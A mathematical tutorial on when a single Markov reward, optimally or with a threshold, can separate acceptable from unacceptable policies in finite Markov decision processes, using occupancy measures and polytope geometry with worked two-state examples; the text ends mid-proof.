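# When a single scalar Markov reward can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies

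## What does it mean for a reward to separate acceptable from unacceptable policies?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that takes a series of actions, learns from a numerical signal called the reward. The designer writes the reward, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible over time. Designers rarely start with the numbers. More often they start with some idea of which behaviours would be acceptable and which would not, and need a reward that matches it. Whether such a reward exists is a mathematical question, and it has an exact answer when the environment is finite and the designer knows how it works.

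The question grew out of the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. The hypothesis is hard to test as stated, because goals and purposes could be almost anything. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to find the exact requirements on goals under which it holds. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the dogmas that have shaped the field.

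Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had earlier made part of the hypothesis testable by defining what a goal is. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who will maximise whatever reward she gives him. This separates the question of what the task is from the question of which reward conveys it to Bob. In their account, a task can be a set of acceptable policies, where a policy is a complete rule of behaviour, or a ranking of policies or of individual histories. They proved that for some sets of acceptable policies, no reward of the standard kind conveys the task. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, then required only that acceptable policies reach a threshold that unacceptable ones do not, and restated the problem geometrically. Each policy becomes a point, and the designer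 needs a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a straight line in the plane, with the acceptable points on one side and the unacceptable ones on the other.

### Environments, policies and value

The standard model is the finite Markov decision process. Apart from the reward, it consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, transition probabilities T(s′|s,a), a start state, and a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1. T(s′|s,a) is the probability that the agent lands in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. These components make up the environment, which is also called a controlled Markov process. Abel and colleagues include γ in the environment, so the designer chooses only the reward. They point out that a model with a single start state can also represent a random start,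 because one can add a new first state from which every action leads to a randomly drawn state.

A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a randomised policy assigns each state a probability distribution over actions. Both depend only on the current state. There are |A|^|S| deterministic policies, so ten states and four actions give 1,048,576 of them.

A Markov reward is a real number r(s,a) for each state-action pair. The agent receives the same number each time it takes action a in state s, however it got there. Abel and colleagues use Markov rewards because they are standard in reinforcement learning and match how other disciplines quantify the immediate worth of a state of affairs. They also argue that a reward that could depend on the whole history would be very hard to learn from, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

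Some authors write the reward as r(s,a,s′), so that it also depends on the next state. Within one environment, this doesn't change which policy values a reward can produce. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that averaging r(s,a,s′) over next states, weighted by their transition probabilities, gives an r(s,a) under which each policy has the same value as it had under r(s,a,s′). The replacement works only for those transition probabilities.

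The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects from the start state. Discounting multiplies a reward received t steps in the future by γᵗ. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. We can also think of γ as the probability that the process continues after each step. At γ = 0.9, the agent then lasts ten steps on average, and the expected undiscounted reward it collects before the process stops equals the discounted value.

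A very small environment is enough to show most of this at work. It has two states, s0 and s1, and two actions, a1 and a2. The agent starts in s0, either action moves it to the other state, and γ = 0.9. (Abel and colleagues use a two-state, two-action environment in several proofs, and Miura plots its policies at this discount factor.) Write π12 for the policy "a1 in s0, a2 in s1", and likewise π11, π21 and π22; these are all the deterministic policies there are. The actions have no influence on where the agent goes. It is in s0 at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and its discounted visits there sum to

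1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26.

The agent is in s1 at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, so s1 gets a weight of 0.9/(1 − 0.81) = 4.74. The weights of s0 and s1 add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. s0 gets slightly more weight only because the agent starts there.

### Two ways for a reward to agree with the designer

Let G be the set of policies the designer accepts and B the set the designer rejects, with no policy in both. The pair (G, B) is a specification. In Abel and colleagues' definition of a set of acceptable policies (SOAP), the designer picks G from the deterministic policies and puts every other deterministic policy in B. Such a specification is complete. Miura's definition also allows the designer to leave some policies unsorted and to put randomised policies in either set.

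Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in a plain-language summary of their paper, describe a robot that must go all the way round the block in a small grid, in either direction. The acceptable set G then contains two policies, clockwise and anticlockwise. The unacceptable set B contains all the others, including those that set off clockwise and turn back.

Sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable lets a designer make a distinction that naming only the best policy does not. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world from a well-known textbook, in which one square is a goal and another is on fire. If the task is simply "the optimal policy", an agent that walks into the fire and one that stays at the start forever both count as non-optimal, with nothing to distinguish them. Sorting lets the designer accept the second and reject the first. But it allows only one division, so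 a designer who accepts only the policies that reach the goal still puts both agents in the same group.

Suppose the designer of the two-state environment wants the agent to take a1 in s0 and doesn't care what it does in s1. Then G = {π11, π12} and B = {π21, π22}. If the reward is 1 for every use of a1 and 0 for every use of a2, the values calculated from the visit counts are 10 for π11, 5.26 for π12, 4.74 for π21 and 0 for π22. Whether this reward captures the specification depends on what we require of it.

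An **optimal realisation** is a reward under which every policy in G is optimal and no policy in B is. The reward just tried fails because π12's value is well below the maximum of 10. A reward of 1 for taking a1 in s0 and 0 for everything else succeeds. Under it, π11 and π12 both have value 5.26, the highest possible, and the other two policies have value 0. Abel and colleagues call this equal-SOAP.

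A **threshold realisation** is a reward together with a number c such that every policy in G has value at least c and every policy in B has value less than c. The first reward does meet this definition, with c = 5 or any other c above 4.74 and up to 5.26.

Optimality is the natural requirement for a designer who intends to give an agent the reward to maximise. If the specification is complete and the agent finds an optimal deterministic policy, that policy is acceptable. Optimality also gives all acceptable policies equal value, which suits a designer who is indifferent between them, as with the two directions round the block.

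A threshold suits a designer who wants to score candidate policies and accept those that score high enough. The acceptable policies may then differ in value, and a designer often prefers some of them to others. For example, a delivery robot that takes ten minutes is better than one that takes fifteen, even if both are acceptable. Miura takes the threshold version from the theory of constrained decision problems, in which a policy is feasible when certain expected sums satisfy their limits.

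Abel and colleagues call the threshold reading range-SOAP and word it slightly differently. They ask for some ε ≥ 0 such that every acceptable policy's value is within ε of the optimal value and every other policy's value is further away. Setting c to the optimal value minus ε recovers the threshold. They describe the acceptable policies as near-optimal, but the definition puts no upper limit on ε, so an acceptable policy's value can be far below the optimal value.

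Every optimal realisation is also a threshold realisation, with c set to the optimal value. The converse fails, since Abel and colleagues give a specification that has a threshold realisation but no optimal one. They still treat the optimal reading as canonical, mainly because it fits inside their more general notion of a ranking of policies. For a designer, the choice between the readings is more practical and depends on how the reward will be used.

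Both readings depend only on the values of policies from the start state. In practice, a reward is also meant to help the agent learn quickly by guiding it along the way, and two rewards that realise the same specification can differ greatly in how well they do this. Abel and colleagues deliberately leave learning out of their definitions.

### Value as a weighted count of visits

The value of a policy mixes together the policy, the transition probabilities, the discounting and the reward. Only the last of these is under the designer's control, so it pays to pull it apart from the rest. For a policy π, let

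ρ(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(at step t the agent is in s and takes a),

where t runs over 0, 1, 2 and so on. This is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The vector ρ of all these numbers, one for each state-action pair, is the occupancy measure of π.

The value is then a weighted sum of occupancies. The expected reward at step t is the sum over all pairs of r(s,a) times the probability of that pair at step t. Discount each step, add up, and change the order of the two sums:

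value = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ Pr(s and a at step t) · r(s,a)
= Σₛ,ₐ r(s,a) · Σₜ γᵗ Pr(s and a at step t)
= Σₛ,ₐ r(s,a) · ρ(s,a)
= r·ρ.

We can change the order of summation because there are finitely many rewards, so they are bounded, and the factors γᵗ make the series converge absolutely. The last line is the dot product of two vectors with |S||A| entries each. Skalse and Abate describe policy evaluation as having two stages, where the first maps the policy to ρ without using the reward and the second is linear in ρ.

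The entries of ρ always sum to 1/(1 − γ), since the agent is always in some state and takes some action there. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) multiplies every entry by 1 − γ, so that they sum to 1 and form a probability distribution. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) leaves ρ unnormalised, as in the formula above, so that value equals r·ρ with no correction factor. The choice doesn't affect separability, since it only rescales every vector by the same factor.

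In the two-state environment each policy puts all 5.26 visits to s0 on one action and all 4.74 visits to s1 on one action:

| Policy | ρ(s0,a1) | ρ(s0,a2) | ρ(s1,a1) | ρ(s1,a2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π11 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |
| π12 | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 |
| π21 | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 |
| π22 | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 |

With a reward of 1 for a1 and 0 for a2, each policy's value is the sum of its first and third entries, which gives the values above.

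### Policies that no reward can tell apart

Value depends on a policy only through its occupancy measure ρ, so two policies with the same ρ have the same value under every Markov reward. Two policies have the same ρ exactly when they agree in every state that either visits.

Abel and colleagues give the simplest case, which uses a different two-state environment where the agent never reaches s1. The policies π21 and π22 both take a2 in s0 and differ only in the action they would take in s1. If the designer accepts π21 and rejects π22, no reward can separate them under either reading. Miura calls a specification consistent when no acceptable policy shares its occupancy measure with an unacceptable one, and treats inconsistent specifications as degenerate.

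That seems right, because an inconsistent specification requires a difference in value between policies that never behave differently in any state they reach. Deleting unreachable states, as Skalse and Abate suggest doing for convenience, solves the problem in this example but not in every environment. Suppose the agent's first action sends it permanently left or permanently right. Two policies that both go left but differ in the right-hand states have the same occupancy measure, even though those states are reachable. A designer who cares how the agent would have behaved had it gone right cannot express that through expected reward from the start state. Consistency therefore has to be a condition on the specification itself.

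### The set of all occupancy measures

Not every list of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. An agent cannot leave a state more often than it arrives there, so the visits have to balance. For every state s′,

Σₐ ρ(s′,a) = start(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ T(s′|s,a) ρ(s,a), and ρ(s,a) ≥ 0 for every pair,

where start(s′) is 1 if s′ is the start state and 0 otherwise. On the left are the discounted visits to s′. On the right are the ways of getting there: the agent may begin in s′, or it may take some action a in some state s and land in s′ one step later, and the one-step delay costs a factor γ. Milosevic and Scherf derive these Bellman flow equations in just this way, by splitting off the first step and noticing that what remains is the original sum with the clock moved on by one.

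The balance conditions are also sufficient. Take any non-negative ρ that satisfies them and define a policy by

π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σₐ′ ρ(s,a′),

that is, in each state use each action in proportion to its share of the visits. Where the denominator is zero, choose anything. The state totals of ρ then satisfy the balance equations for this particular policy. Those equations have only one solution when γ is less than 1, and the true visit counts of the policy are a solution, so the two coincide. One can therefore forget about policies and work with solutions of the flow equations, at no loss except for behaviour in states that the agent never visits.

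In the two-state environment, let x0 and x1 be the total visits to the two states. The equations are then x0 = 1 + 0.9·x1 and x1 = 0.9·x0, which again give x0 = 5.26 and x1 = 4.74. These totals are the same for every policy, and a policy controls only how each total is divided between a1 and a2.

A set that finitely many linear equations and inequalities cut out of space, and that does not run off to infinity, is a polytope, the many-dimensional relative of the polygon. This one is the occupancy polytope. Its dimension follows from counting. There are |S||A| unknowns and |S| equations, one per state. The equations are independent: pick one action for each state, set all other entries to zero, and what remains is the square system for the visit counts of a deterministic policy, which always has exactly one solution. So the solutions lie in a flat space of dimension

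|S||A| − |S| = |S|(|A| − 1).

The polytope has that full dimension if the agent can reach every state. In that case, the uniformly random policy gives every entry of ρ a positive value, so one can move slightly from that point in any direction the equations allow. Each state the agent cannot reach lowers the dimension by |A| − 1. The polytope for the environment with ten states and four actions has dimension at most 30, and it contains the occupancy measures of all of the environment's deterministic policies, of which there are about a million.

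The vectors have four entries, but the set is only two-dimensional, which is why Karwowski and colleagues draw one of their own examples, also with two states and two actions, as a flat figure. In the running example, the set is a rectangle, with ρ(s0,a2) on the horizontal axis, ranging from 0 to 5.26, and ρ(s1,a2) on the vertical axis, ranging from 0 to 4.74. The other two entries follow from the totals. π11 is at the lower left corner, π21 at the lower right, π12 at the upper left and π22 at the upper right, and every randomised policy is on the edges or inside.

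Deterministic policies sit at the corners in general, not only in this example. A corner of a polytope is a point that is not a weighted average of two other points in the polytope. Suppose the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy d were an average, with positive weights, of two other points x and y. Neither x nor y has negative entries, so both must be zero wherever the average is zero, which includes every action that d doesn't take. An agent with occupancy x therefore does what d does in the start state and in every state it reaches afterward, so x equals the occupancy measure of d. The same holds for y, which contradicts the assumption that x and y were other points, so the occupancy measure of d is a corner.

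The occupancy polytope has no other corners. To prove this, Karwowski and colleagues start with any occupancy measure ρ in which the agent randomises somewhere. They choose a deterministic policy that uses only actions to which ρ gives positive weight, and subtract the largest multiple of its occupancy measure that leaves no entry negative. This makes at least one more entry zero. They then rescale the remainder so that its total is again 1/(1 − γ). It still satisfies the flow equations because they are linear, so the same step can be repeated. Since each round makes at least one more entry zero, the process ends after finitely many rounds. This expresses ρ as a weighted average of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, so the polytope is the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of those measures.

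A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at some corner, which gives the textbook result that every Markov reward has an optimal deterministic policy. A randomised policy can tie with it but can't beat it.

### Flipping a coin between policies

Suppose an agent tosses a coin before it starts, follows π for ever if the coin lands heads, and follows π′ for ever if it lands tails. If heads has probability λ, the expected discounted visits to each pair are

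λ·ρ(s,a) + (1 − λ)·ρ′(s,a),

simply because an expectation over the coin is an average. So weighted averages of points in the polytope have a concrete meaning: they are what one gets by tossing a coin between policies.

An agent that does this has to remember how the coin landed, so it does not follow a policy in the strict sense, in which the choice depends only on the current state. But the average satisfies the flow equations, since both of its ingredients do, and the recovery formula turns it into an ordinary randomised policy:

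π″(a|s) = [λ·ρ(s,a) + (1 − λ)·ρ′(s,a)] / Σₐ′ [λ·ρ(s,a′) + (1 − λ)·ρ′(s,a′)].

The single policy with the same occupancy as a mixture of two policies usually differs from the average of their action probabilities. Consider an agent that can stay in its start state or leave it for good, with γ = 0.9. The policy that always stays makes 10 discounted visits to the start state, and the policy that leaves at once makes 1. Choosing between them with one fair coin toss at the start gives an average of 5 discounted visits in which the agent stays and 0.5 in which it leaves. The single policy with the same occupancy must therefore stay with probability 5/5.5, about 91%, at each visit. An agent that stayed with probability 50% each time would make only 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1.82 discounted visits, compared with 5.5 for the mixture. The recovery formula weights each policy by how often it visits the state,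 so the policy that stays gets ten times the weight here.

This complication doesn't arise in the two-state environment, because all policies visit s0 equally often, and the same is true of s1. Choosing between π12 and π21 with a fair coin gives the occupancy measure (2.63, 2.63, 2.37, 2.37), in the order of the table's columns. The single policy with the same occupancy measure picks a1 and a2 with probability one half each on every step.

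The coin-tosser always uses different actions in s0 and s1, while the step-by-step randomiser often uses the same action in both. An onlooker could eventually tell them apart, but they have the same occupancy measure, so no Markov reward gives one a higher value than the other. Choosing between π11 and π22 with a fair coin gives an agent that always uses the *same* action in both states, and it has the same occupancy measure too. The occupancy measure depends only on how often each action occurs in each state, not on which action in s0 went with which action in s1.

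### A reward as a direction in space

For a fixed r and c, the points ρ at which r·ρ = c form a hyperplane. Changing c moves it parallel to itself, and changing r tilts it. Miura observes that a threshold realisation is such a hyperplane, with the occupancy measures of G on it or on its high side and those of B strictly on its low side.

Different rewards can describe the same cut. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and replace the reward by

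r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Multiplying each flow equation by Φ(s′) and adding them up shows that r′·ρ equals r·ρ minus Φ at the start state, for every policy. All values shift by the same constant, so the same policies stay optimal, and a threshold needs only the same shift. This is called potential shaping, and Skalse and Abate show that the terms it can add form a space of |S| dimensions. A designer therefore has |S||A| numbers to choose, but |S| degrees of freedom among them don't affect how policies compare, which leaves |S||A| − |S|, the dimension of the polytope.

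The rectangle makes this visible. Call its coordinates p = ρ(s0,a2) and q = ρ(s1,a2). The value of any policy is then

5.26·r(s0,a1) + 4.74·r(s1,a1) + u·p + v·q,

where u = r(s0,a2) − r(s0,a1) is what the agent gains by switching to a2 in s0, and v = r(s1,a2) − r(s1,a1) is the same for s1. The first two terms are the same for every policy. Of the four rewards only the two differences u and v affect the comparison, and together they give a direction in the plane of the rectangle.

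A reward of 1 for every use of a1 gives the value 10 − p − q. The threshold c = 5 corresponds to the line p + q = 5, with the two left-hand corners, π11 and π12, on the higher-value side and the two right-hand corners on the lower-value side. The margin is narrow, since p + q is 4.74 at π12 and 5.26 at π21. Rewarding only a1 in s0 gives the value 5.26 − p. This is highest where p = 0, the left edge of the rectangle, which contains both acceptable policies and neither unacceptable one. For a threshold realisation, the line may cut through the rectangle anywhere between the two groups of corners. For an optimal realisation, it must touch the rectangle without crossing its interior and pass through every acceptable corner.

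## When can one reward make every acceptable policy optimal and no unacceptable one?

For a reward r, let V* be the highest value any policy achieves. The hyperplane r·ρ = V* touches the occupancy polytope, and no point of the polytope lies beyond it. The points where they touch are the occupancy measures of the optimal policies, and they form a face. In the two-state environment, the faces are the rectangle's corners, its edges and the whole rectangle. Rewarding only a1 in s0 makes the left edge optimal, as before, and a reward of 0 for everything makes the whole rectangle optimal because all policies tie. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026) applies the same geometry to environments whose rewards change between episodes, so the agent has to track the optimal face as it changes.

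An optimal realisation therefore exists exactly when some face contains the occupancy measures of every policy in G and of no policy in B. It is enough to check whether any policy in B lies on the smallest face that contains G. That face lies inside every other face that contains G, so if it contains a policy in B, they all do.

### A test on visited pairs

Say that a policy visits the pair (s,a) if its occupancy measure has a positive entry there. For γ strictly between 0 and 1, this just means that an agent following the policy has some chance of taking a in s at some point. The following test is our own deduction from the geometry rather than a result from the literature, though its ingredients are standard:

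**An optimal realisation exists exactly when every unacceptable policy visits some state-action pair that no acceptable policy visits.**

Suppose the designer wants a1 in s0 and doesn't care which action is chosen in s1, so G = {π11, π12}. Together, these policies visit a1 in s0 and both actions in s1. A suitable reward exists because the unacceptable policies, π21 and π22, both visit a2 in s0, which neither acceptable policy does.

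We can prove that the condition is sufficient by constructing a reward. Let U be the set of all pairs that at least one acceptable policy visits. Suppose the reward is 0 for every pair in U and −1 for every other pair. Then no policy can have a value above 0. Acceptable policies never leave U, so they have value 0 and are optimal. An unacceptable policy that visits a pair outside U has a negative value, equal to minus its discounted visits outside U. In the example, π21 and π22 each have value −5.26.

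*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer a reward from the behaviour of several imperfect demonstrators. It uses essentially the same reward as above to determine when one more demonstrator narrows down the candidates. Its version is 1/n on each of the n pairs that the existing demonstrators visit and 0 elsewhere, which is the reward above with 1 added everywhere and the result divided by n. All the existing demonstrators are optimal under it. A new demonstrator with a share α of its discounted visits on other pairs falls short of the optimum by α/n, which can be very small. Similarly, an unacceptable policy that rarely leaves U passes the test here, but its value is only slightly below that of the acceptable policies.

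To prove that the condition is necessary, suppose that r makes every acceptable policy optimal and that some unacceptable policy b visits only pairs in U. We need to show that b is optimal too.

Let ρ̄ be the average of the occupancy measures of the policies in G. (If G is infinite, average over finitely many policies that together visit all of U.) Each of these policies has value V*, so r·ρ̄ = V*. Now start at ρ̄ and move a small distance directly away from b:

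ρ′ = ρ̄ + ε(ρ̄ − ρᵇ), with ε > 0.

This new vector satisfies the flow equations, because ρ̄ and ρᵇ both do and the start-state terms cancel in their difference. It also has no negative entries if ε is small enough. The only entries that could fall below zero are at pairs that b visits. All of those are in U, where ρ̄ is positive. So ρ′ is the occupancy measure of some policy, and that policy's value is

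r·ρ′ = V* + ε(V* − r·ρᵇ).

If b were worse than optimal, the bracket would be positive and the new policy would have a higher value than an optimal policy, which is impossible. So b is optimal, and r does not separate it from G.

The step away from ρᵇ would fail if b visited a pair outside U. The average ρ̄ is 0 at that pair, so subtracting any positive multiple of ρᵇ from ρ̄ would give a negative number of visits there.

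The two halves of the proof also show that the smallest face containing G consists of all occupancy measures that are 0 outside U. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes such faces using bounded ratios between measures. With finitely many pairs, the ratio of one occupancy measure to another is bounded whenever the second is positive wherever the first is, so it is enough to check which pairs a policy visits.

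When a specification passes the test, the 0/−1 reward is one of many that work. Kim and colleagues consider the set of all rewards that make a given occupancy measure optimal, and prove that any reward in the relative interior of this set, meaning away from its edges, makes exactly the smallest face containing that measure optimal. Applied to ρ̄, this means that for such a specification, every reward that makes G optimal also excludes B, except possibly for rewards on the edge of the set. In the two-state example, π11 and π12 are both optimal exactly when the two actions in s1 have equal rewards and switching to a2 in s0 does not increase the return. Such a reward fails to exclude π21 and π22 only if switching in s0 leaves the return unchanged, in which case all four policies tie.

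### The discount factor hardly matters

The test depends only on which pairs a policy has some chance of visiting, so its result is the same for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. The same 0/−1 reward therefore works for all these values of γ.

Earlier work found a similar independence in a related setting, where the reward depends only on the state and a policy counts as optimal only if it is optimal from every state. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives a recipe for moving a set of optimal policies from one discount factor to another. Let V(s) be the optimal value of state s under the old reward and the old γ. For a new discount factor γ′, the recipe sets the new reward to

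R′(s) = V(s) − γ′ maxₐ E[V(s′)],

where the expectation is over the next state s′. The optimal values stay as they were, and so does the set of optimal policies. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) characterises which sets of deterministic policies can be optimal sets, and again the answer does not vary with the discount factor.

However, rewards that depend only on the state can express less. In the two-state environment, both actions in a given state lead to the same next state, so such a reward gives all four policies the same value. The visited-pair test requires a reward that can penalise an action directly.

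### Optimal behaviour can be recombined

The form of the test can also be explained one state at a time. Let Q*(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally from then on. In every state it visits, an optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q*. Whether an action has the highest Q* depends on the reward and the environment, not on how the agent reached the state or which optimal actions it takes elsewhere. An agent can therefore combine actions from different optimal policies in different states and still be optimal, as long as each policy visits the states where its actions are used. The agent can even switch between these policies' actions each time it returns to the same state.

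*Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes* proves that both kinds of borrowing also preserve optimality for agents that maximise their long-run average reward per step, if the process is unichain. Unichain means, roughly, that under any policy the agent ends up circulating in a single group of states, wherever it started.

This is a problem for the robot that must go all the way round the block, in either direction. The clockwise and anticlockwise policies both visit every square on the route but take opposite actions there, so U contains both actions on every square of the route. A robot that sets off clockwise, turns back at the next corner and then shuttles back and forth forever uses only pairs in U. Any reward that makes both full circuits optimal therefore makes the shuttling optimal too.

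A designer who accepted only the clockwise circuit would not have this problem, because a robot that turned back would then visit a forbidden pair. No Markov reward can make two policies optimal while excluding the combinations of them. Abel and colleagues describe inexpressible tasks in general as those involving policies whose values must be correlated. Their best-known example, in which the agent must use each action exactly once in the two-state environment, is inexpressible for the same reason as the robot's task.

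### Optimal sets as menus

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, express the same limit in terms of permitted actions. In Proposition 1, in an appendix, they state that a set of policies, which may include randomised ones, is the full set of optimal policies for some reward if and only if each state can be given a non-empty list of permitted actions such that the set consists of exactly the policies that choose only from these lists.

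The proof is short. Given a menu, the reward is 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others. Conversely, given a reward, the menu for each state consists of the actions with the highest Q*, which is the same for all optimal policies.

The proposition is exact when every policy reaches every state, for example because the agent may start anywhere. A policy then visits the pair (s,a) whenever it takes action a in s with positive probability. This makes the set U a menu containing, for each state, all the actions that some acceptable policy uses there. An unacceptable policy passes the visited-pair test if it takes an action outside this menu in at least one state, so the two results agree.

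Skalse and Abate define an optimal policy as one with the highest expected value over the starting distribution. Under that definition, a policy can choose a suboptimal action in a state it never reaches and still be optimal. The policies that are optimal from every state are exactly those that choose only optimal actions in each state. A designer can require this stronger form of optimality by having the agent start in a random state, with every state possible. Abel and colleagues considered requiring acceptable policies to be better than unacceptable ones from every state, but compared values from the start state because it is simpler. They note that many tasks that are inexpressible from the start state remain so under the stronger requirement.

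### An action in a state the agent never reaches

The simplest case is the environment of Abel and colleagues in which the agent never reaches s1. The designer accepts only π21, which visits only a2 in s0, so U contains only that pair. The policies π11 and π12 pass the test because they take a1 in s0. But π22 also visits only a2 in s0, so it fails.

Any specification inconsistent in Miura's sense fails the test in this way, because two policies with the same occupancy measure visit the same pairs. To fix the specification here, the designer only has to move π22 into G or leave it unsorted. A reward of 0 for a2 in s0 and −1 for a1 in s0 then makes every acceptable policy optimal and no unacceptable one.

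Abel and colleagues point out that an axiom in Silviu Pitis's earlier work on the decision theory behind discounting explicitly rules out preferences that depend on an unreachable state. The robot's problem is different because anyone watching would see the unacceptable policy behave nothing like the acceptable ones.

### Always moving in the same direction

Abel and colleagues give "always move in the same direction" in a grid as an example of a task that no Markov reward can express, as do Skalse and Abate. The state is the agent's position, and G contains four policies: always left, always right, always up and always down. Their conclusion is right, but the reason depends on where the agent starts.

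Suppose the grid is three by three and the agent starts in a random square. Each of the four policies then has some chance of visiting every square, so together they use all four actions in every square, and U contains all 36 state-action pairs. Any reward that makes the four acceptable policies optimal therefore makes all 4⁹ = 262,144 deterministic policies optimal, including ones that zigzag. Skalse and Abate explain the failure in this case by noting that any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies must itself be optimal.

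Suppose instead that the agent always starts in the centre and always moves in the direction it chooses, staying where it is if a wall blocks it. The four acceptable policies then lead to different squares at the first step and have no squares in common after that. The policy "always right" takes the agent to the square on the right, where it keeps trying to move right forever. Another policy also goes right in those two squares but would go up in all the others. It isn't one of the four, so a complete specification puts it in B, yet it behaves exactly like "always right". The specification fails because it is inconsistent, as in the environment where the agent never reaches s1.

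If the agent starts in the centre and the designer only wants to exclude agents that actually turn, one reward can make every acceptable policy optimal and no unacceptable one. The reward is 0 for any first move out of the centre and for continuing in the same direction from the next square, and −1 for everything else. A deterministic policy that turns must do so after leaving the centre, so it receives a reward of −1. The agent's position is enough to determine which way it came, because each outer square on the four paths belongs to only one of them, but it isn't enough if the start is random.

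### A tree where the optimal policies are not a menu

A three-state environment illustrates the gap between the menu and the visited-pair test. In the start state s0, action a leads to s1 and action b leads to s2. The agent then stays in that state and chooses between c and d at every step. The reward is −1 for each use of d and 0 otherwise, and γ = 0.9.

Write a policy as three letters, for its actions in s0, s1 and s2. There are eight deterministic policies:

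| Policy | Pairs it visits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| acc, acd | a in s0, c in s1 | 0 |
| adc, add | a in s0, d in s1 | −9 |
| bcc, bdc | b in s0, c in s2 | 0 |
| bcd, bdd | b in s0, d in s2 | −9 |

The optimal policies are acc, acd, bcc and bdc. If G consists of these four and B of the rest, the test gives the right answer, since every policy in B reaches s1 or s2 and takes d there, and no policy in G does.

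But no menu allows exactly these four policies. A menu that allows both acd and bdc must permit a and b in s0, c in s1 and d in s2, so it also allows bcd, which goes to s2 and uses d there forever. Conversely, a menu that permits a or b in s0 and only c elsewhere allows just two deterministic policies, acc and bcc. No reward makes exactly those two optimal, because acd behaves just like acc.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that, as a consequence, the set of policies that are optimal from every state is always convex, but the set of policies that are optimal from the start state need not be. A set of policies is convex if averaging the action probabilities of any two policies in it gives another policy in the set. In the tree, acd and bdc are both optimal from the start state, but averaging them gives a policy that chooses each action with probability one half in every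 state. This policy therefore takes d half the time, whichever way the agent goes, and its value is −4.5.

This is consistent with the claim that optimal policies form a face, which is convex, because that claim is about occupancy measures. Averaging the occupancy measures of acd and bdc means tossing a coin at the start and then following the chosen policy throughout. An agent that does this never uses d, because each policy assigns d only to the state it avoids.

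### Why a randomised policy is never the only optimum

A designer can choose a reward that makes any given deterministic policy the only optimal one, apart from policies that differ from it only in states they don't reach. If G contains just that policy, U contains one action for each state the policy visits, and any policy that behaves differently must at some point take another action in one of those states. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves a similar result, that any policy is optimal under some reward and a deterministic one can be the only optimum. Skalse and Abate consider the problem "rather trivial" if a task is just one desired deterministic policy, which is partly why they define a task as a ranking of all policies.

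Some randomised policies cannot be made uniquely optimal. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that should play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. The environment needs only one state and three actions. At γ = 0.9, always playing rock has the occupancy measure (10, 0, 0), and the other two pure policies have (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10). The polytope is the triangle with these corners, and the even mixture, (3.33, 3.33, 3.33), is at its centre. The only face that contains the centre is the whole triangle, so any reward that makes the mixture optimal makes every policy optimal. Equivalently, the mixture's value is the average of the three pure policies' values, which equals their maximum only if all three values are equal.

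The same holds in any finite environment. If a policy randomises in a state it visits, its occupancy measure is a weighted average of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies that visit only state-action pairs it also visits. If the randomising policy is optimal, so are those deterministic policies. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows by contradiction that the occupancy measure of such a randomising policy is not a corner of the polytope of occupancy measures. Every corner of a polytope is the only maximum of some linear function, so if this occupancy measure were a corner, some reward would make it the only optimum. That is impossible because every reward has a deterministic optimal policy.

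Randomising is a sensible way to play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who looks for patterns, so a designer could well want the agent to do it. A Markov reward can make the even mixture optimal by making all three throws equally good, but then always playing rock is optimal too.

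## When can one reward and a threshold separate the two sets?

For a threshold realisation, the hyperplane may cut through the occupancy polytope instead of only touching it. Miura's Proposition 2 states exactly when a suitable cut exists:

**For finite G and B, a threshold realisation exists exactly when the convex hull of G's occupancy measures and the convex hull of B's occupancy measures have no point in common.**

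Miura takes this result from a 1965 paper by O. L. Mangasarian on separating patterns by linear programming. It is a special case of the hyperplane separation theorem, and its proof also constructs a reward.

To prove one direction, suppose r and c realise the specification. The value of a weighted average of occupancy measures is the average of their values with the same weights. Any average of the occupancy measures of acceptable policies therefore has value at least c, and any average of those of unacceptable policies has value less than c, so no occupancy measure can be both kinds of average.

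For the other direction, suppose the hulls do not meet. Both are closed and bounded, so there is a point x in G's hull and a point y in B's hull that are as close together as possible, at some positive distance. Let

r = x − y and c = r·x.

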